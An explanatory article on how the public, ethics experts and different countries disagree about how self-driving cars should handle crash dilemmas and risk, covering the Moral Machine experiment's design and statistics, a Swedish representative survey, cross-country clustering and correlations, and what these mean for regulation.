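# Public, expert and national disagreement over machine moral decisions, and what it means for regulation

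## What moral decisions do machines make, and whose preferences are being compared?

The designers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance how it will respond to other traffic, and some of those decisions affect which road users face more danger. Members of the public, ethics experts and people in different countries want different things from such a car, especially in crashes where someone is bound to be harmed. Researchers have studied this disagreement since the mid-2010s, mostly through surveys about imagined accidents.

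The transport engineer Goodall (2016) describes a typical case in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. A self-driving car is heading for a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. Braking alone will not slow the car enough to save the child. The car can stay on the road and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill the one person on board. This is a crash dilemma, a situation in which every option harms someone, so the car's programming determines who is harmed.

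A human driver in that position has perhaps a second to react, and what she does is closer to a reflex than a decision. Goodall points out that in a self-driving car, software replaces instinct, and programmers may have written it years before the crash. They are in no danger and have time to debate what the car should do. Every car of the same type then runs that software, so a single answer about children and tunnel walls applies to a whole fleet. Because the answer exists before the accident, a government can inspect it, ban it or require a different one, which it can't do with a driver's reflex.

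Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argue in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that even a situation this unlikely needs attention, because unlikely events will happen with millions of cars on the road, and because a program needs a decision rule for the case even if it never comes up. A decision rule is an instruction that yields an action. It need not mention children or tunnels. For example, "brake and stay in lane" would also determine what the car does.

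It is less clear who should pick the rule. Bonnefon and colleagues name car buyers, manufacturers and governments as candidates. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* argues that designers who answer such a personal question on a driver's behalf are being paternalistic, and that drivers should answer it themselves. That argument has some force for the person in the car, but less for the child, who had no part in buying the car.

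### The trolley problem and two moral outlooks

Cases like the tunnel descend from a puzzle in moral philosophy. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. In today's best-known version, a bystander can pull a switch to send the trolley towards the one. Most people say that pulling it is acceptable. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley and save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge onto the track, and most people say that this is wrong. They also say that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five dying ones. In each case, acting would kill one person and save five, so the numbers alone cannot explain why the verdicts differ. The trolley problem, in its strict sense, is the question of what does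 explain the difference. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) uses the phrase in this sense, while journalists tend to use it for any single case in which someone has to die.

Two broad moral outlooks can lead to different judgements in these cases. On the harm-minimising outlook, the right action is whichever one causes the least total harm, so one death is better than five and the method hardly matters. The best-known view of this kind is utilitarianism, though Bonnefon and colleagues use the word narrowly, calling a car utilitarian if it minimises casualties even at the expense of its own passenger's life. On the rights-based (or "deontological") outlook, there are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to reduce total harm. Pushing the man off the bridge crosses such a limit because it uses his body as a tool. Turning the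 trolley arguably does not, so someone with a rights-based outlook can still favour saving the five at the switch. This makes survey answers harder to interpret, because a respondent who spares the larger group in one scenario does not necessarily favour minimising harm in general.

Harm minimisation and strict rules both give results that few people would defend when they are coded crudely. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Software that simply minimises harm will always steer towards the helmeted rider because he is more likely to survive, which penalises him for wearing a helmet. Goodall takes this as a sign that the software perhaps should ignore some information, or that maximising safety is too simple a goal. He also discusses a proposal for strict rules that ranks what a car must avoid: pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles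 second, objects third. A car that followed this ranking literally might speed up for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would lead to a much milder collision.

### Publics, experts and lawmakers

Researchers know the views of the lay public almost entirely through surveys, and the samples vary a good deal. Bonnefon and colleagues paid American volunteers 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative survey in Germany. The Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors chose between two outcomes of a crash, was open to anyone.

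Professional ethicists mostly express their views in published arguments, so there is seldom a percentage to compare with the public's. An official ethics commission is appointed by a government and has to produce one text, whatever its members think individually. Engineers, company staff and regulators know the cars through their work but may have no training in ethics. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars, in what they describe as the first qualitative research into that group's ethical opinions.

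When researchers report that two countries differ, they are in practice comparing two lay publics, or whichever members of those publics answered. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) compared 130 countries in this way, with national samples ranging from 101 to 448,125 people.

It also matters whether a group is stating a preference, a recommendation or a law, because all three can be expressed as "the car should do this". Moral Machine respondents strongly favoured sparing the young, which is a preference shown by their choices on a website. In 2017 a German government commission recommended prohibiting any distinction between potential victims by age or other personal features, such as gender or fitness. The recommendations were published as a list of ethical rules, but they were official guidance and did not bind manufacturers. A law on self-driving cars would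 bind them, but it might not mention age at all.

Public preferences, expert judgments and policy do not follow from one another. Awad and colleagues found a public preference for sparing the young, but write that policymakers need not adopt it. They measured it mainly for a practical reason: even if ethicists agreed, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the answer and refused the cars. This is a prediction about behaviour, which could come true even if the public is wrong about the ethics. The 2026 paper *Goodness behind a wheel*, on moral judgment in simulated traffic, cites several scholars who advocate a "hybrid" method that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment.

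### Risk before any crash

Most driving never involves a dilemma over who dies. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) separates dilemmas in which harm to someone is unavoidable from those that arise in normal driving, such as how hard to brake. The second kind are questions of risk distribution, meaning how driving choices such as lane position and following distance divide the chance of harm among road users.

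Goodall gives an example from a patent. A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a freeway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the small car would be less severe, so software that maximises overall safety moves the car slightly to the right. On nearly every trip nothing happens, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars will have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody asked either group. Following distance raises a similar problem. If the software leaves extra room behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a collision, which tend to be heavy, more of the remaining crashes will involve small, cheap cars and the people who can't afford anything else.

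The arithmetic underneath is simple. In formal risk analysis,

risk = magnitude of the bad event × probability that it happens.

A Google patent that Goodall reproduces describes a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving left would give a better view but brings small dangers, and each gets a penalty equal to its magnitude multiplied by its probability. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. The software can add up the penalties for each manoeuvre and compare the totals. The figures are only illustrations, but somebody had to decide that hitting the pedestrian counts five times as much as hitting the oncoming vehicle, and that is a moral judgment, although it looks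 like an engineering input.

The total risk to road users depends on whose risk a car's software counts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios, including junctions, merges and motorway driving. They compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that balanced its own risk against everyone else's. The balanced version took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third version, which counted only other people's risk, did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The size of these effects deserves some caution because the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how unsure other road users were about the car's next move. The study is still convincing enough as evidence that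 the choice of whose risk to count changes who bears it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often true crash dilemmas will occur. Awad and colleagues call the frequency extremely hard to estimate, even for human drivers, because those who died cannot report whether they faced a dilemma and those who survived may not have noticed one. Some philosophers think such dilemmas will almost never occur. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip and the limits on the information available to a car. Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Nyholm summarises, doubts that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would have time to make a meaningful choice about it.

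The imagined cases also leave out the uncertainty of real driving. According to the 2023 paper *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the Moral Machine's creators acknowledged that their scenarios treated the characters' identities and who would live as 100% certain. Real software has to work with estimates more like those in Goodall's example: 90% confidence that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run out, and 98% confidence that the next lane is empty. The accidents so far also look different from the imagined cases. The first death that Nyholm lists, in 2016, involved no choice between victims. A Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck because its sensors had not properly distinguished the truck from a bright sky.

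Keeling, as Nyholm reports him, still defends the artificial cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, that help people work out their priorities whether or not the scene ever occurs. This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests reading the surveys as evidence about priorities and hardly at all as a guide to likely crashes. Davnall's argument would not remove the moral question, because always braking in a straight line is also a decision rule, with its own victims. Krügel and Uhl add that everyday traffic constantly redistributes risk, so braking does not avoid the question.

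### A short chronology

- 2015: Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November, and newspapers took up the subject at about the same time. These were not quite the first. Goodall cites a 2014 study on how much risk a passenger should accept to protect pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they were catching opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and that it might not last.
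- 2016: The same researchers published those surveys in June and, with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened the Moral Machine to the public. The German government appointed its ethics commission that year.
- 2017: The German commission published its rules, which Awad and colleagues describe as the first official attempt anywhere to guide the ethical choices of self-driving cars.
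- 2018: In March an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The Moral Machine results came out in October, with 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.
- 2026: On 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a United Nations agency announced the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. They set common safety requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that they arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

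## What does the public say a self-driving car should do?

Most of the evidence about what the public wants comes from the Moral Machine, in which about 2.3 million people had taken part by December 2017. The results are very precise, but they come from people who chose to take part. They can be checked against a much smaller survey of a representative sample in Sweden.

### How the Moral Machine works

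A visitor to the site sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one picture and swerves in the other, and skulls mark the characters who die in each case. The visitor clicks on a picture to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?"

In one example from Awad and colleagues, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the light, while swerving kills the three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who wants the car to stay on course may want to protect the boy, penalise the jaywalkers or favour passengers in general, or may just dislike swerving. A single answer can't show which of these reasons mattered, so the researchers varied all of these features at random and looked for patterns across millions of answers, a method known as conjoint analysis.

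The dilemmas come in sessions of 13. Each side of a dilemma has one to five characters from a cast of twenty. Twelve of these are men and women who are ordinary adults, elderly, large, athletes, executives or doctors. The other eight are a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma in each session is entirely random. The remaining dilemmas test species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each.

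Within those twelve, the two groups differ as little as possible in other ways. In a gender dilemma, a female doctor is matched with a male doctor. In an age dilemma, each boy is matched with a man or an elderly man, and each girl with a woman or an elderly woman. In a number dilemma, both sides start with the same characters and one side gets up to four more. The published result for "social status" is narrower than the label suggests, because Awad and colleagues left out doctors, pregnant women and criminals to focus on executives and homeless people.

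Three more attributes vary at random in every dilemma, which brings the total to nine:

- which group dies if the car stays on course (2 possibilities)
- whether both groups are pedestrians, or one of the two is in the car (3 possibilities)
- whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no signal at all (3 possibilities)

The first six attributes allow 1,421,927 pairings. Multiplying by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

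### What an AMCE measures

To separate the nine attributes, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. This is the change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. For age, it is

AMCE = (share of younger groups that respondents spared) − (share of older groups that they spared).

The published value is 0.49. That does not mean that 49% of people favour the young. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains it as a gap of 49 percentage points, and the design of the experiment makes it possible to recover the two shares behind the gap. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, and the respondent has to spare exactly one of them, so the shares add up to 1:

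younger + older = 1
younger − older = 0.49
younger = (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745
older = 1 − 0.745 = 0.255

In every 1,000 age dilemmas, respondents spared the younger group about 745 times and the older group about 255 times. An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that respondents always spared the younger group.

The AMCE does not measure how many people hold a preference. It would be about 0.5 if half of the respondents always spared the young and the other half ignored age, and also if every respondent spared the young three times out of four. A government might want to treat the divided public in the first case differently from the ambivalent public in the second.

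The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researchers chose to show. In the main results, a younger group always faces an older one, women always face men, and so on. The team later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young against young, but left them out of the analysis. Awad and colleagues expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. When both groups are young, respondents have to spare one and sacrifice the other, which pulls the average towards 50%. The effect of age would drop to about 0.25, while the effect of number would stay the same. The order of the nine effects therefore depends partly on the design.

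The same is true of the entirely random dilemmas, where replacing a lone adult with a lone girl raised the probability of survival by only 0.15, probably because the other side could contain anyone, including a much larger group.

### What visitors preferred

The published article gives a numerical AMCE for age, and its supplement gives one for staying on course. The other seven appear only as bars in a chart. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) gives rounded values for six of those, which it uses as a human baseline for testing AI models. It gives no value for social status, which the published ranking places between obeying the law and fitness. The ranking also places the number of characters between species and age, so its true value must be a little below the rounded 0.6. The last column below converts each AMCE in the same way as the age example.

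| Preference | AMCE | How often respondents chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | about 0.6 | about 80% |
| More lives over fewer | between 0.49 and 0.6 | 75–80% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | about 0.3 | about 65% |
| Higher over lower social status | roughly 0.2–0.3 | 60–65% |
| Fit over large | about 0.2 | about 60% |
| Women over men | about 0.1 | about 55% |
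| Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 | about 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues single out the first three as strong preferences and possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. In an earlier version of the article, they call the preferences for women and for pedestrians weak. In the published version, they describe the preferences for women, athletes and executives as weaker but clear.

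Visitors to the Moral Machine barely cared whether the car had to swerve, at least once they knew who would die on each side. This was the smallest effect, and it may be the most surprising one for a philosopher, because many rights-based views put great weight on the difference between causing a death by acting and letting one happen.

Awad and colleagues also ranked individual characters, using random dilemmas with a single character on one side. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest. Elderly people ranked below the homeless person, and the criminal ranked below the dog. This last result is easy to overinterpret, because it compares averages across dilemmas with many different characters on the other side, and few respondents can have had to choose between a criminal and a dog.

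### Differences between groups of respondents

Awad and colleagues analysed the 492,921 visitors who filled in an optional survey about themselves after a session. They split these respondents by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and calculated all nine effects for the two ends of each split. Every effect had the same direction in every group. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women over men, but women did so more strongly. Awad and colleagues conclude that such differences matter for theory but are not essential information for policymakers.

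In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) examined the same human data and also found no reversals. The largest differences were between older and younger respondents and between men and women, while conservatives and progressives gave similar answers. In all 130 countries with enough data, respondents on average preferred to spare the larger group, the young and people of higher status, though these preferences were much stronger in some countries than in others.

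However, the finding that older people also favour sparing the young is largely about people in their thirties and forties. Awad and colleagues compared the oldest quarter of their respondents with the youngest quarter, and Kim and colleagues started their older group at age 32. The finding therefore gives little evidence of what the people who would lose most from such a rule think.

The published sizes of these differences are confusing too. The article says that men are 0.06% less inclined than women to spare female characters, which looks like a regression coefficient mislabelled as a percentage. If so, men spared the female characters in about six fewer dilemmas out of every 100 than women did, a gap of about 12 points on the AMCE scale. That would be small beside the 49 points for age but about as large as the overall preference for sparing women, so the weaker preferences would depend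 noticeably on who answers.

### Who answered, and what reweighting can fix

People took part in the Moral Machine because they heard about the site and chose to visit it, not because researchers sampled them. Participants often shared their results, which is how the site spread. About 70% of them were men, and most of those who filled in the survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. More than a proportionate share of answers came from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France.

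The huge number of answers does not correct for any bias in who chose to take part. The standard error for age is 0.0008, so chance alone could hardly have moved the result from 0.49 to 0.50. But a standard error measures only chance variation in sampling. If people who enjoy such websites think differently from those who don't, adding another ten million visitors of the same kind would not remove the bias.

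The simplest of Awad and colleagues' three replies is that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt self-driving cars first. That may be good enough for a carmaker, but it is less useful to a regulator, because the cars also affect pedestrians who will never buy one.

Awad and colleagues' second reply is post-stratification, which means reweighting a sample so that its make-up matches that of the population. If young men made up twice as large a share of the sample as of the country, each young man's answers would count half. The researchers sorted American respondents by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells, then gave each cell its weight in a large census survey. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these cover less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for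 the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

Reweighting corrects only the imbalances that the team measured. It assumes that a 65-year-old woman who visited the Moral Machine thinks like 65-year-old women who have never heard of it, which Awad and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. They reweighted the data for only one of the 130 countries.

The third reply is that the answers match facts about countries that other researchers had established independently. Across 72 countries, the further a country's culture is from that of the United States on the World Values Survey, the further its Moral Machine answers tend to be from American ones (correlation 0.49). Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the answers contain real information about how countries differ.

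A correlation of this kind cannot show that the measured strength of any preference is accurate. If the site attracted the same sort of young man everywhere, and in each country these men favoured children by 10 points more than their compatriots did, every national figure for that preference would be 10 points too high, but the differences between countries would not change. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

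### A representative sample in Sweden

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, avoided most of this problem by surveying a sample that resembled the Swedish population. In spring 2017 they invited 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg survey panel, balanced by sex, age and education, and 1,317 of them made a total of 12,815 decisions. Participants were 49 years old on average, the same as the adult population, and 54% were men. They were somewhat richer and better educated than Swedes overall.

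Participants all read about the same kind of accident. A self-driving car is travelling at the speed limit when a huge rock falls in front of it. If the car continues, it hits the rock and everyone in the car dies. If it swerves, it kills the pedestrians in the other lane, who would otherwise be safe. Each participant was asked to judge as an impartial spectator and made ten choices, with one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians.

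Habla and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions. In the basic version, everyone is an adult of the same age and the pedestrians are crossing legally. In the second, the pedestrians are crossing on a red light. In the third, they are ten-year-old children crossing legally.

| | Adults crossing properly | Adults crossing on red | Children crossing properly |
|---|---|---|---|
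| Choices that spared the pedestrians | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Choices that saved the larger group, where there was one | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| People who always spared the pedestrians | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| People who always saved the larger group | 24% | 23% | 13% |

About two-thirds of the choices saved the larger group, but only about one participant in five did so consistently. Saving the larger group doesn't always show support for minimising deaths, because protecting pedestrians often has the same result. With four pedestrians and two passengers, for example, someone who always protects pedestrians saves the larger group without considering the numbers. In the basic version, three-quarters of the choices that saved more lives also spared the pedestrians.

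Habla and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these motives. It estimates how many passengers the car has to save before the average respondent will let it hit people on the road. The estimate has two parts: a large fixed number of passengers for hitting anyone at all, and a smaller number for each further pedestrian. The fixed number is high in the basic version. With one pedestrian on the road, the average respondent wants the car to drive into the rock even if that kills three passengers, but not if it kills four. Each further pedestrian raises the threshold by about one passenger, so with two pedestrians the average respondent wants the car to drive into the rock even if that kills four.

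The average respondent is indifferent between saving two passengers and saving a pedestrian who is crossing on red. If the pedestrian is a child, it takes about six passengers to reach indifference. The survey showed no car with more than five passengers, so the figure for children is an extrapolation, and it is safer to read it as "more than five".

These answers don't fit either moral outlook neatly. A strict harm-minimiser would steer the car into one pedestrian to save two passengers, while someone who thinks it is always wrong to steer into a bystander would refuse even to save five. The average Swede refuses until swerving would save far more people than it kills. Habla and colleagues compare this to "threshold deontology", the view that a moral prohibition holds until breaking it would prevent enough harm. The average could hide a mixture of strict rule-followers and strict harm-minimisers,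 and it seems to in part, since 53% of respondents never swerved in the basic version.

The Swedish results support the Moral Machine's findings on children and jaywalkers. Respondents in both studies protected the young more and people who break traffic rules less, and the Swedish result cannot be explained by a sample full of young male enthusiasts. It is less certain which factor matters more. Age clearly outweighed legality on the Moral Machine. In Sweden, crossing on red lowered the share of choices that spared pedestrians by 17 points, while being a child raised it by only 11. But the share started at 78%, so it had little room to rise. Measured in odds, which allow for this, the two effects are almost equal, at a factor of about 2.3 each.

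The studies differ most over whether to spare passengers or pedestrians. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the pedestrians in about 55% of the relevant dilemmas worldwide, and the Swedes did so in 78% of theirs. Part of the gap may arise because sparing the pedestrians in the Swedish accident always means staying on course, so people who dislike swerving are more likely to choose it. The Moral Machine varies whether the car swerves independently of who is spared. But adding its visitors' small preference for staying on course to their small preference for pedestrians gives only about 58%, which leaves 20 points of the gap unexplained.

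The rest could come from the sample, or from the pedestrians in the Swedish study always being out of danger until the car turned towards them. The two studies can't separate these explanations. The preference for pedestrians is also the one that shifted when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data, so it is the least secure of the nine. That is unfortunate for anyone hoping to use the results, because a real car could easily tell passengers from pedestrians, whereas it would have to guess a stranger's age or social status.

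## How do preferences differ between countries, and by how much?

A worldwide AMCE, such as the 0.49 for sparing the young, averages results from countries whose visitors answered differently. In an earlier version of their article, Awad and colleagues wrote that all people in all countries should share the preferences of a universal machine ethics. Their data do not meet this demanding standard, although countries mostly agree on which side to favour and differ in how strongly.

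### How 130 countries became three clusters

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet addresses and kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. For each one, they calculated the same nine AMCEs as for the whole world.

They then standardised the numbers, because some preferences vary much more between countries than others. The standardised value, or z-score, is

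z = (country's AMCE − average of all countries) / standard deviation of all countries.

A negative z-score means only that a preference is weaker than average. Suppose the average country has an AMCE of 0.45 for sparing the young, and the standard deviation is 0.05. A country at 0.35 then gets a z-score of −2, even though its visitors still spare the younger group in 67.5% of age dilemmas. Standardising also gives all nine preferences equal influence on the grouping, so the tiny preference for staying on course counts as much as the large one for humans over pets.

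The last step was hierarchical clustering. The method needs a distance between countries, and the researchers used the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to nine dimensions:

distance = √[(difference in z₁)² + (difference in z₂)² + … + (difference in z₉)²].

The clustering procedure starts with 130 groups of one country each. At each step, it merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups (Ward's method), until one group remains. This produces a tree of countries, and the analyst decides where to cut it. Awad and colleagues cut it into three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern.

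Clustering will produce groups even from data that have no real ones, so the results need checking. Awad and colleagues compared different clustering methods and numbers of clusters, tested their grouping against random ones, and called the pattern "fairly robust". To rule out an effect of translation, they repeated the analysis without people who had read the written descriptions of the characters, and found the same clusters. The grouping also broadly matches the Inglehart–Welzel map, which other researchers had drawn from surveys of cultural values.

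A small country's position is much less certain than the overall pattern. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 200 dilemmas about age. The standard error of the AMCE is then about 0.06, so if the true preference among a country's visitors is 0.49, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.37 and 0.61. Most national differences in this preference are smaller than that range.

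### What sets the clusters apart

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. Within it, the Scandinavian countries and the Commonwealth countries each form a subgroup. The Eastern cluster contains countries with a Confucian tradition, such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence, so the cluster names match geography only roughly.

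The clusters differ most clearly on age. The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster, with the Western cluster in between. The preference for sparing people of higher status follows the same order. The preference for sparing humans over pets is much weaker in the Southern cluster than in the other two, and the preferences for sparing women and fit people are strong there.

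The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people who cross legally over jaywalkers are about equally strong in all three clusters. But countries within a cluster can still differ. As the next part shows, the preference for legal crossers varies with national income, and the clusters contain both richer and poorer countries. This weakens the case for using these two preferences as the starting point for an international rule, although a car could at least detect both attributes.

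A cluster is therefore a poor guide to the preferences of any one country in it. China and Japan are both in the Eastern cluster, yet China has one of the weakest preferences of any country for sparing the young, while Japan has the weakest of all for sparing the larger group. A regulator interested in what Japanese respondents prefer would learn more from Japan's own figures than from the cluster's.

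### Which national characteristics go with which preferences

Awad and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the national AMCEs with published statistics about each country. The correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the countries in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Moral Machine result | National characteristic | Correlation | Countries |
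|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | Individualism | 0.50 | 87 |
| Difference from American answers | Cultural distance from the United States | 0.49 | 72 |
| Sparing the young | Individualism | 0.43 | 87 |
| Sparing higher status | Economic inequality | 0.41 | 98 |
| Sparing legal crossers | Income per person | 0.34 | 110 |
| Sparing legal crossers | Rule of law | 0.30 | 122 |
| Sparing women | Women's health and survival | 0.29 | 104 |

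These correlations are moderate. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one ranking associated with the other, is 25% for individualism and sparing more lives, and only 8% for women's health and sparing women. Many countries must therefore depart from each pattern.

Awad and colleagues suggest explanations for most of the patterns. Individualistic cultures stress the distinct value of each person, so people in them may give more weight to each extra life. Collectivistic cultures stress respect for older members of the community, which would weaken the preference for sparing the young. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions may be more tolerant of jaywalkers because they see more people break rules without punishment.

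The preference for sparing women is stronger in countries where women do better on a measure of health. This measure combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the sex ratio at birth, which is a sign of whether parents abort or kill girls. Awad and colleagues interpret the stronger preference to mean that people treat men as more expendable where they devalue women's lives less.

All of these reasons are plausible, but the correlations cannot establish any of them, and Awad and colleagues say they are not trying to identify the causes. For example, they offer two explanations for the link between inequality and preferences about status. Daily contact with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or a society's egalitarian norms may influence both how much inequality it tolerates and how its members answer the Moral Machine. Either explanation could produce a correlation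 of 0.41, but inequality is a cause only in the first.

National characteristics also tend to be correlated with one another. Richer countries usually have stronger courts and more individualistic cultures, so a correlation between preferences and one of these characteristics may really be due to another. Awad and colleagues ran regressions that control for several characteristics and report that their results held. That is somewhat reassuring, but a regression can only adjust for characteristics that have been measured. It is also unclear how much independent evidence the 87 countries provide, because some, such as Denmark and Norway, share so much history that they are hardly separate tests of a theory about culture.

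Some of the link between national income and attitudes to jaywalking might also come from the self-selected sample. People who visit such a site may be much richer and better educated than average in a poor country, but closer to average in a rich one.

A link between countries, even a causal one, may not hold between individuals. Respondents from unequal countries favour executives over homeless people more strongly, but this doesn't mean that rich respondents do so more than poor ones in the same country.

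The explanation based on respect for older people needs something more specific than collectivism. Mexico is far more collectivistic than the United States on the individualism index that the researchers used, yet Mexicans have a slightly stronger preference for the young than Americans do. The Southern cluster, which includes many collectivistic Latin American countries, has the strongest preference for the young. Respect for older people may still explain the answers from East Asia.

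### Direction, strength and the meaning of a zero

The public website for the Moral Machine results shows each country's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. For sparing more lives over fewer, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0.00. Japan's score does not mean either that the Japanese don't care how many people die or that they are evenly split.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* sets out the formula behind these scores, which the website applies separately to each preference across 117 countries:

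score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE).

The country with the lowest AMCE gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 1, whatever the raw values are. An example with three invented countries shows how this scaling affects a preference they all share.

| Invented country | AMCE for sparing more lives | How often people spare the larger group | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
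| A | 0.40 | 70% | 0.00 |
| B | 0.52 | 76% | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 80% | 1.00 |

If the raw values for countries A, B and C are 0.40, 0.52 and 0.60, country B's score is (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.60. People in all three countries favour the larger group by a wide margin, and actual choices differ by only 10 percentage points between the two ends of the scale. The scores would be exactly the same if the raw values were 0.01, 0.13 and 0.21, although people in country A would then be almost indifferent.

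Japanese respondents spared the larger group in about 69% of the dilemmas designed to test this preference (an AMCE of 0.374). This is the lowest figure among the 130 countries, but still a clear preference for sparing more lives. Awad and colleagues say only that the preference for sparing women appeared in "nearly all" countries, so a few countries may differ from the rest in the direction of that preference as well as its strength.

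Under the formula, a score of 0.50 is halfway between the lowest and highest AMCE. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* describes it as the median country, but if most countries were bunched near the top, the median country would score well above 0.50.

The scores also depend on which countries are in the comparison. When Ng and Kasneci tried to reproduce the website's scores for age using all 130 countries, some of their results differed from the website's by as much as 0.12. The discrepancy disappeared once they removed Guernsey and Réunion, which have the two highest AMCEs for sparing the young, at 0.642 and 0.598. Without them, the highest value falls to 0.585, and every remaining country except the lowest gets a higher score, even though nobody's answers have changed. The two most extreme values probably came from small territories because small samples produce extreme results by chance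 more often than large ones.

Those figures also allow an estimate of the raw values behind the age scores. The size of the discrepancy implies that the lowest national AMCE is about 0.32, and the formula then gives the other values.

| Country | Score for sparing more lives | Score for sparing the young | Approximate AMCE for sparing the young | How often respondents spared the younger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
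| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |

In their actual choices, Americans spared the younger group about 74% of the time and Chinese respondents about 67%. The website makes this difference look larger, showing the American preference for the young as six times as strong as the Chinese one. The difference is large enough to matter to someone designing a car for both markets, but respondents in all 117 countries usually spared the younger group, at rates from roughly 66% to 79%.

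The strength of a country's preferences matters when two of them conflict. A rule to save the larger group when everything else is equal would suit the majority in all 130 countries. But if a car can save either two elderly people or one child, a public that cares a lot about age and little about numbers might choose the child, while a public that shares both preferences but gives more weight to numbers might choose the elderly pair. So countries can agree on every preference taken separately and still disagree about particular crashes.

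### Trolley cases in 42 countries

In a second large comparison, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 participants' answers to three trolley dilemmas, in ten languages. Each dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several others.

Two of the three cases are the familiar switch and footbridge dilemmas. In the third, the switch sends the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the group if the body of the man on the side track didn't stop it. The loop case falls between the other two because the rescue depends on the man's body blocking the trolley, as in the footbridge case, but nobody has to touch him.

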